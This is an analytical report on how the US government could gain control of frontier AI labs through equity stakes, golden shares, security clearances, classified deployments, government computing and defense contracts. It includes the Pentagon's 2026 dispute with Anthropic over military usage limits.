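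Later technology deals were smaller. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other quantum computing companies in return for shares. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the government's stake in GlobalFoundries was 1%. Roytburg found that some of the quantum deals were closer to term sheets than signed agreements. The federal government keeps no single list of its holdings, and some of the companies are private and file nothing with the securities regulator. Outsiders may therefore know that a stake exists but not which decisions need government consent.

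### The US Steel golden share and a seat on the board

In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the US government received a golden share. According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), the share lets the government block a move of the headquarters, the transfer of production or jobs abroad, cuts to promised investment, and some plant closures. The government can also appoint and remove one director. The share pays no dividends and carries no other voting rights.

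The White House used this power within three months. US Steel had announced it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois but keep the plant's roughly 800 workers at the same pay. According to the White House's account in WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would invoke the golden share, and US Steel reversed the decision. The company said it had found a way to keep supplying the plant and would not discuss the White House's claim. If the account is right, the threat alone changed a production decision at a company in which the government had no financial interest.

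A golden share in an AI lab could give the government a veto over releasing a model or transferring its weights. If the veto also covered frontier training, and the government had a copy of the finished model to use freely, the arrangement would pass the control test for nationalization even though the government owned only one share.

These powers can also outlast the president who negotiated them. PublicSource reports that Trump or someone he names controls the US Steel share while he is in office, and that the powers go to the Treasury and Commerce Departments under any other president. But some protections are temporary, with those for Granite City expiring in 2027 and those for the company's other plants in 2035.

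In November 2025 Trump filled the government's seat on U.S. Steel's board with David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) limits the appointment to Shapiro's time in government, unless Trump directs otherwise. Shapiro has one vote and Nippon Steel can appoint up to eight directors, so he can't run the company. But he can learn about its plans before the public does, which would give officials more time to use the golden share against them.

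Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI chose him, and the president cannot remove him. His contacts and experience may make it easier for OpenAI to work with intelligence agencies, but companies in ordinary regulated industries often recruit former officials. His appointment is therefore weak evidence for any of nationalization, partnership or arm's-length regulation. A serving official on the board whom the president could appoint or dismiss would be much stronger evidence against arm's-length regulation.

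### A cut of Nvidia's and AMD's sales

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that the chip designers Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. Fortune (2025) reports that he originally wanted 20% from Nvidia. The government had stopped the sales in April, and the companies needed licenses to resume them. Later that month Nvidia told investors, in a filing quoted by Capital Brief, that officials had expressed "an expectation" of payment but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also said it had not yet shipped any of the chips under the new licenses.

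In December, Trump then announced that the government would take 25% of sales of more powerful chips. By mid-January 2026 the payment had become a tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a charge on a narrow set of imported chips not meant for use in the United States. Chips going from Taiwan to China therefore had to pass through the United States first. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* attributes the detour to doubts about the earlier arrangement's legality, since a tariff was less likely to face the same challenge in court.

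These deals gave the government income but no say over which chips Nvidia designs or who runs the company. Its power came from the export licenses, which it already controlled, but it now had a financial incentive to approve more sales. When a published tariff replaced the private bargain, the payments looked more like arm's-length regulation, although officials still had to license the exports.

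### Large stakes and small ones

The US bailouts of General Motors and the insurer AIG show how little lasting control a majority stake can bring. The government lent AIG $85 billion in September 2008, took the right to almost 80% of the company and replaced its chief executive. After General Motors went through bankruptcy in 2009, the Treasury held about 61% of the new company. It chose to vote only on major matters such as electing directors, and left the design and sale of cars to managers. The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in 2012 and its last General Motors shares in 2013.

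Officials had the most power over General Motors before the government became its majority owner. In March 2009, when the company could not survive without federal loans, the Obama administration forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner. The administration did not need voting shares to do this because it could refuse the loans and let the company fail. For AI labs, a cash shortage is therefore a more worrying route to government control than a small government stake in a healthy company.

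The bailouts also had more supervision than today's deals. Congress gave the $700 billion rescue program its own inspector general and an oversight panel, Roytburg notes, and the current portfolio has neither.

In China, by contrast, a tiny stake comes with considerable influence. Officials use "special management shares", often about 1% of a company, to obtain a board seat or a say over sensitive decisions. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a major AI developer, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that government venture capital in Chinese AI companies also often comes with some decision-making rights. In a study it cites, the government had invested first in 71% of the companies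 that had raised both government and private venture capital.

Beijing also steers labs in which it holds no shares, so its shares do not explain all of its influence. The board seat probably gives officials earlier information and a more convenient way to use power they already have. The same share would be much less useful in a country where courts could stop the government from retaliating.

### Proposals to share ownership of the labs

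OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a government stake in AI companies long before Trump discussed it in public. Deutscher reports that White House officials had been talking to Altman about the idea for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate the shares. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in businesses using AI, and could pay the returns to American households.

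On June 5, days after Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the leading AI companies, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner with the companies". This would be a financial partnership, since households would share the gains and he did not propose giving officials a say over training or release. People involved had discussed stakes of 1–5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

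Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. A fund would hold all the shares together, and officials might use any votes attached to them. Trump Accounts would spread ownership across millions of personal accounts, although whoever managed the accounts might still cast the votes.

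In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's offer could be a 5% stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth about $43 billion. OpenAI wanted the other leading labs to give up similar stakes. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, Tom's Hardware reports. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The CHIPS Act had supplied the money for the government's stake in Intel, but the labs had no similar grants to convert into equity.

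The timing of the proposed stake was awkward because the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Some investors dismissed the offer as a publicity stunt or a way to win favor. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the labs may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. If so, the company proposing the stake expects it to reduce government interference.

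Anthropic supported sharing the gains from AI but made no public offer of its own stock. In a June policy framework, it raised the possibility of sovereign wealth funds and of investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out". Also in June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, so the two sides were poorly placed to negotiate over shares.

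Sanders's bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give the government far more power. The companies would transfer their shares all at once to a fund under a seven-member commission. The Free Press Journal says the fund's votes and board seats would let the government block corporate decisions. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

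Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, which would cost about $340 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the fund. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor he expects the labs won't pay normal dividends for a very long time. Until the labs paid dividends, the fund would have to borrow or sell shares to make its payments, and every sale would reduce its voting power.

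No lab had publicly agreed to give the government equity by early December 2026, and Sanders's bill had not become law. The White House had released no details of its own plan as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service. Executives at Microsoft and Meta and some Republican senators had been unenthusiastic about the idea. The lack of a quick deal is slight evidence against a broad financial partnership, but it is almost no evidence either way about nationalization, which doesn't depend on such a deal.

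### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. The first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The price fell below $83 within a week, but Fortune reported that by December 4 it was about 45% above the offer price. That implies a value of around $2.2 trillion.

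At that price, a 5% stake would cost about $110 billion, four times what the government had put into all 30 of its earlier deals. A bare majority would cost about $1.1 trillion, well over the size of the 2008 rescue fund, and buyers usually have to pay extra for control. The government also could not buy a majority on the stock exchange, because the base offering was 980 million shares, only about 5% of the company. The government would have to negotiate with large shareholders or force them to sell.

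If the US government took Anthropic's property by force, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation. A public share price gives courts an obvious starting point for valuing the company, which makes it harder for officials to argue for a low figure. A public listing also gives ordinary investors and pension funds a reason to oppose a takeover. Listed companies have to disclose important agreements to their shareholders, as Intel did, so outsiders are more likely to learn the terms of any future government stake in Anthropic.

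The government could meet the control test without buying any stock, so none of this makes control without ownership much more expensive. If it seized the weights, it might owe compensation, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, but probably much less than the price of the company. The listing therefore makes formal nationalization less likely relative to other forms of government control.

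That could change quickly in a crash. General Motors and AIG were cheap because they were failing. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House for assurances that it would not bail out OpenAI or its competitors. According to Quartz, she was concerned that a government with a stake in a lab would have a strong incentive to rescue it. In a rescue, the government could start with a small passive stake and end up setting conditions for a company that had no other source of money.

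### Do stakes lead to control?

One argument that stakes lead to control is that voters will blame officials for the unpopular decisions of a company the government partly owns, which gives officials a reason to interfere. Officials can do so without using the government's votes, because they also control licenses, contracts and permits. Intel warned investors about the combination of the government's shares and its "substantial additional powers" over laws and regulations. A later administration would also inherit the stake and might use it differently.

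The R Street Institute, which supports free markets, objects to every kind of government stake for similar reasons. It argues that a government that owns shares will prefer some companies and technical approaches over others, and that labs will compete for political favor. Its most distinctive concern is that officials could use their influence over an AI company to shape what its models tell people, and it cites the White House's intervention at Granite City as an example of similar influence. It suggests broad-based taxes as one alternative.

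Granite City is good evidence of how the government can use a golden share, but not of what it would do with a passive stake. US Steel had signed an agreement that let the government block some plant closures, and the White House threatened to use it. Intel's agreement gives the Commerce Department no power to keep a factory open. R Street's concern about informal pressure is harder to dismiss, but the government can also put that kind of pressure on companies it doesn't own, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Semafor's reporter suggested that those controls could be a step toward public equity, in which case government control would come before ownership.

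Supporters of a wealth fund reply that a government can share in companies' profits without controlling them. The Alaska Permanent Fund, one of the models for Altman's proposal, invests the state's oil money and pays residents an annual dividend. It does not run the companies whose shares it holds. But it spreads its money across many companies, so its returns depend little on any one of them. A fund that held shares in only a handful of AI labs would lose heavily whenever a regulator delayed an important model. Its managers and the households receiving its dividends would have a reason to oppose the delay.

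A financial stake might weaken regulation instead of giving the government control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) argues that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, would give the government an incentive to help the company grow. This effect is easy to exaggerate, because the government already has an interest in companies' success through the 21% federal tax on their taxable profits. But many labs have little profit to tax, while the value of a stake changes with the share price every day.

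The reply holds for a fund with no votes, board seats or special consent rights. A government heading toward any of the three end states might create such a fund, so it would be a poor signpost. Sanders's fund would not fit that description because it would have votes and board seats. A small golden share covering training or the transfer of weights would be more informative than either fund, even if it had no market value.

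## Security clearances, classified deployments and classified compute

The rules that protect classified information can give officials a veto over who handles a lab's weights, even if the government owns no shares in the lab. A lab that does no classified work can hire whomever it likes and keep its weights on any server it trusts. Once it accepts classified work, federal officials decide which of its employees, offices and computers can take part. This gives them little control over the lab if a small team does the work for one customer, but a great deal if the work is training the lab's best model.

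### How secrecy rules reach a company

An employee who handles classified information needs a personnel clearance, and the employer needs a facility clearance, which covers the company and not just a building. A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must need access to the information for a legitimate government purpose. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for countering insider threats must all hold clearances. Other executives can sometimes go without clearances if the company formally excludes them from access.

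Facility clearances can be slow to obtain. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets contractors for the Pentagon, handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete.

Each cleared employee must pass a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need specific information for a classified contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company must request as few clearances as its work requires and may not build "a cache of cleared employees". A lab therefore can't clear its whole research staff as a precaution. If hundreds of its researchers suddenly received clearances, either the government had given them secret work or the rule had changed. That would be more informative than clearances for a few engineers.

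Computers need separate approval. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". IL5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, IL6 is for information up to Secret, and IL7 is the Pentagon's label for more sensitive classified systems.

A company can also lose its clearance because of foreign investors, which matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all taken money from Gulf state funds. Officials ask whether a foreign interest could direct the company's management in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work, so owning some shares is not enough to disqualify a company. In serious cases, the foreign owner can keep its investment by giving up most of its ownership rights to US citizens whom the government has approved and cleared (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Several European defense companies run American subsidiaries under similar arrangements, which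 give the government a say over who controls the subsidiaries without nationalizing them.

### A ladder of involvement

A lab can become involved in classified work to very different degrees.

| Step | What the government gains | What the lab can still do without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Some staff hold clearances to serve a government customer | Technical help and advice | Train, release and sell any model |
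| A finished model runs on classified networks | A model for secret work, sometimes on government machines | Train, release and sell any model |
| The lab trains a copy further on classified data | A version that nobody else can use | Train, release and sell the original |
| The lab trains its frontier model in a classified facility | Control over the site, and perhaps over the weights | Train elsewhere, if it has the chips |
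| Everyone who touches the weights must hold a clearance | A veto over the lab's technical staff | Very little frontier work |

A lab can get security clearances for some staff and run a finished model on a classified network while still being regulated at arm's length. Software companies have sold databases and office programs to intelligence agencies on similar terms for decades. Training a copy of the model on classified data is closer to a partnership, because the lab and the government jointly make something neither could make alone, though the lab still decides what to train for everyone else.

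Nationalization can begin when frontier training moves into a classified facility, because the government could then classify the weights. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Weights that a lab trains with its own money and data therefore fall outside the classification system, however dangerous they are. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which Congress made secret no matter who works it out.

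If the lab instead trained the model under a government contract, officials would have a much better case for classifying the weights. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) covers secrets that contractors develop as well as those they receive. A company that loses its facility clearance must return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A lab whose frontier weights were classified could therefore have to hand over the model, while a lab with a small cleared sales team would only have to give back some files.

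Officials can revoke a facility clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect secrets or can't meet the security requirements. This power is narrower than a general power to stop training, but officials themselves decide whether a company has failed to meet those conditions. Judges have also been very reluctant to second-guess the government about individual clearances since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

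A classified training site amounts to nationalization only if officials can use their control of the site to stop the lab from training a frontier model anywhere, and can also run the finished model as they see fit. If the lab can train an equally capable model in its own data center the following month, it is still a partner. A law requiring clearances for everyone who handles frontier weights would remove that alternative, but it would meet only the first of these conditions unless the government also had a model of its own. Congress could also impose such a law on every lab as an unusually strict security regulation.

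A government that has a finished model on an isolated network still depends on the lab if it can't order the model's replacement, because a frontier model's lead may last only months. This is a reason not to draw the line lower, at the point where the model reaches that network. The lab can't switch off that copy from outside, though, so a contractual right to withdraw it may be worth little in a dispute.

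### Where the labs stand

Fortune (2024) reported that in late 2024 the military was using generative AI mostly in small projects and tests. Less than two years later, service members could use special versions of ChatGPT and Grok at IL5, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had also made ChatGPT Gov, which civilian agencies can run in Microsoft's government cloud. These products handle no classified information, so they fall below the first rung of the ladder.

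The Pentagon went further on May 1, 2026, when its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy their technology on the department's IL6 and IL7 networks. They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The others supply chips, cloud services or open-weight models.

OpenAI had published parts of its own agreement two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the deployment is cloud-only and OpenAI runs the safety software around the model, with cleared engineers helping the customer and cleared safety researchers involved. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. These terms let the Pentagon use the model without giving it a copy it can run freely.

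The national laboratories have more physical control over a model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Having a copy on a government machine comes closer to meeting the second half of the control test, but the laboratories did not decide whether OpenAI should train the model or its successor.

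The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos is harder to classify, because nearly everything known about it comes from unnamed sources. In April 2026, two of them told Axios that the agency was using Mythos Preview, although its parent department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (*Scoop*, 2026). By June, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The same month, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). This ability gives officials a good reason to want Mythos, regardless of their opinion of Anthropic.

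Parts of the NSA then lost access to the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The White House imposed the limits, so we can't infer much from the episode about whether Anthropic could have cut the agency off. In August, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security site, described the NSA as still testing Mythos on foreign networks. If the accounts are right, Anthropic had staff with clearances inside an intelligence agency that was using its model, while another part of the same department was trying to get rid of Anthropic. That is deep operational involvement, but none of the accounts describes the NSA deciding what Anthropic trains.

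The rest of the Pentagon was leaving Anthropic quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 10. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. A military that can change suppliers in about six months has less reason to take one over, so the switch is modest evidence against the nationalization of any particular lab. The evidence would be stronger if every supplier's model were equally good at the most sensitive work, but the NSA's interest in Mythos suggests that they were not.

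Training on classified data was still only a plan when it became public in March 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, describes training a copy of a commercial model in a secure data center on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and a lab's cleared employees would see it only rarely. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. A copy trained on classified data could contain secrets, so the lab probably couldn't take it back or let staff without clearances examine it.

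By early December 2026, no lab had announced that it was moving frontier training into a classified facility, and no US law required everyone who handled frontier weights to hold a security clearance.

### Advisers, officers and spy catchers

Labs and the government also exchange people and warnings, which makes them look closer than their decision rights suggest. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. An executive on reserve duty has to follow Army orders, but the commission gives the Army no authority over the company. It may still make the company better informed about what the military wants and more sympathetic to it.

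*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts that four labs signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained by suing the department. All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information. The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise", according to an extract published by the AI Now Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. That conflict also limits the contracts' value as a means of control, because officials who rely on a lab's forecasts learn mainly what the lab chooses to tell them.

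Counterintelligence is the most natural area for cooperation, since the labs and the government want to stop the same thieves. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. Prosecutors didn't need Google to be part of the state to bring that case. A cleared company has firmer obligations to report suspicious contacts and to tell the FBI about suspected espionage. The government requires the same of cleared companies that make radios and aircraft parts, so neither prosecutions nor warnings about spies help much to distinguish nationalization, partnership and arm's-length regulation. An official having the power to remove a researcher from a commercial training run would be much better evidence.

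Outsiders may not learn of such a power. The Intercept had to sue for contracts that were partly unclassified, and it was still waiting for most of the documents on classified deployments. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) also raised concerns about what the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools. The lack of public evidence of classified frontier training is therefore only weak evidence that none is happening, although the chips and electricity for a very large run would be hard to hide.

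### Government computing

A government with enough computing power of its own could train a frontier model without using a lab's computers. The best-known classified machine is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in the standard ranking in November 2024. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI training. Running at 40% of that speed, El Capitan would take a little over two months to perform the 10^26 operations that triggered reporting under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times as many operations, which would take El Capitan about 11 months. Training a model on it would interrupt the nuclear weapons simulations it was mainly built to run.

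Private computing sites are much bigger than the government's. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, while OpenAI's data center campus in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, 40 times as much. The Energy Department has been catching up with help from industry. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. xAI already had about twice as many chips, though mostly older ones, at its first site in Memphis.

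Classified cloud regions, which are groups of data centers reserved for secret work, could close the gap sooner. In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and less restricted government regions. That is comparable to Abilene, but the capacity is spread over several regions and much of it will run finished models. Because Amazon will own it, officials could train a frontier model there only by renting a very large share or using emergency powers, and they would still need researchers who knew how.

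In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private developers were to build and pay for the projects. As landlord, the government can set security conditions, but it would have a say over training only if the lease gave it one. A lease that reserved chips for the government in an emergency would point to partnership, while one that required official approval for each large training run would be a step toward nationalization.

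The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a government AI project. President Trump started it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one secure platform. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The department can decide whether to train its own scientific models on this platform and can use them freely afterward, so the Genesis Mission would pass the control test for those models. But a model that predicts how materials behave is not a frontier model, and the labs still train their general-purpose models elsewhere. More cooperation agreements would add almost no evidence of nationalization. The mission would become strong evidence if the department began training a general-purpose model close to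 the best commercial ones, particularly if Congress gave it several years of funding to do so.

### What the defense industry shows

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees about 10,000 cleared companies, and the government has nationalized almost none of them. Lockheed secretly built spy planes during the Cold War while remaining owned by shareholders. Clearances, secure offices and secret contracts are therefore poor evidence of nationalization.

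Defense firms are a useful comparison for the lower steps of the ladder but a poor one for the top, because frontier labs build their government products from the same models they sell to everyone else. A cleared manufacturer can usually separate its secret work from its commercial work, as Boeing does when it builds military aircraft on one production line and airliners on another. Classifying one military copy of a model would leave a lab's commercial business intact, but classifying the underlying weights would threaten all of that business.

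Nuclear energy is a better comparison for labs where everyone needs a clearance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly over the production of fissile material and made nuclear know-how secret by default. Companies such as General Electric ran government plants, but officials decided what the plants made and kept the product, so this was nationalization with private operators. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under license, while keeping sensitive designs strictly secret. Today a European company, Urenco, enriches uranium in New Mexico with classified centrifuges. Universal clearances have thus accompanied both government monopoly and private ownership, and the control test (who decides what is made and who keeps it) correctly distinguishes the two.

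Rough likelihoods show how much the steps differ as evidence. Suppose the chance that frontier models run on classified networks is 0.95 under nationalization, 0.95 under partnership and 0.8 under arm's-length regulation. If the three outcomes start at 30%, 35% and 35%, seeing this happen moves them only to about 32%, 37% and 31%. For a law requiring clearances for all work on frontier weights, reasonable guesses are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, which would move the same starting probabilities to about 79%, 15% and 6%. The second set of guesses is much less certain because there is only one close historical parallel.

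### The cost of clearing everyone

A clearance mandate would be informative partly because it would make labs harder to staff. Non-citizens do not qualify for a security clearance, as DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains. The government can grant a non-citizen a limited authorization, but only up to Secret, only for a specific program or project, and never for intelligence information. The regulations reserve it for rare cases in which someone has unusual skills that a government contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available, so a lab could not staff a research department with these authorizations.

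The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States, which gives some idea of how many people a mandate could affect. These figures don't measure citizenship, and they cover universities as well as companies. Many have since become US citizens and could apply for clearances, although close relatives abroad may complicate their applications. Even so, if a third of a lab's researchers could not get clearances, the lab would have to move them away from its most important work or lose them.

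Some researchers without clearances would take their knowledge to competitors. In 1950 the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. Clearing foreign-born researchers also carries a risk. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on scientists who had fled Europe, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

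The Manhattan Project also shows that a government can change its usual rules on foreigners when it badly wants a weapon, and Congress could write exceptions into a mandate for AI. Officials also have less disruptive options. They can help labs vet their own staff, limit access to the weights to a small group, and keep other researchers on smaller experiments. Washington would probably try these first under any of the three end states. Going straight to universal clearances, and accepting the loss of much of the research staff, would suggest that officials cared more about controlling the weights than about how fast the lab could improve them.

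## Defense contracts and legal compulsion

A defense contract may leave a lab with all its decision rights or transfer most of them to the Pentagon. The outcome depends largely on whether the lab can refuse the terms and still sell to other customers.

When a government only buys from AI labs, it is one customer among many. If it can't agree on terms with a lab, the lab sells to someone else and the government finds another supplier. An exclusive deal can make either side dependent on the other. If the Pentagon buys from only one lab, the military comes to depend on that lab. But when a lab sells its best model only to the Pentagon, officials control its only income and can in effect decide whether the next training run goes ahead. A government can also compel a lab to deliver on terms the lab has rejected, and punish it for refusing.

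### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The contracts run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so each lab could expect at most about $100 million a year. Giving four competitors the same ceiling is what a customer does when it wants to compare suppliers.

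The classified-network agreements of May 2026 weren't exclusive either, since eight companies signed them. But by then the Pentagon had changed its policy on who sets the limits on use. Under the earlier contracts, a lab's usage policy could prohibit some military uses. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under that clause, Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's own lawyers set the limits.

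In late February, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that allows the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement also refers to existing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI kept some practical influence over how the military uses the models because it runs the safety software.

### Anthropic's two refusals

The fullest public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after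 18 months of vetting, and one of the four $200 million awards.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic objected to the word "lawful", because it believed Congress had not written existing law with AI's abilities in mind.

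The Pentagon's best argument was operational. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to make that call in the middle of a battle. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, 2026 that the Pentagon had other vendors, none of which would ever have a veto over it.

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets officials exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and would cut it off from the department's partners. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. This second threat implied that Claude was too important to lose, which conflicted with labeling it too dangerous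 to use. By then Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying the new military network, according to Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal news site, reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act. Anthropic received formal notice of the supply-chain designation on March 4. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning to say they were "very close" to a deal.

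Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to its other business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

The court record also shows that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change a model or switch it off once it was deployed. Its two prohibitions existed only in the contract. The Pentagon could have used the model it already had for anything if it had been willing to break the agreement, but it still depended on Anthropic for better versions of Claude.

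### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to sabotage by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2018 law directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

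Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

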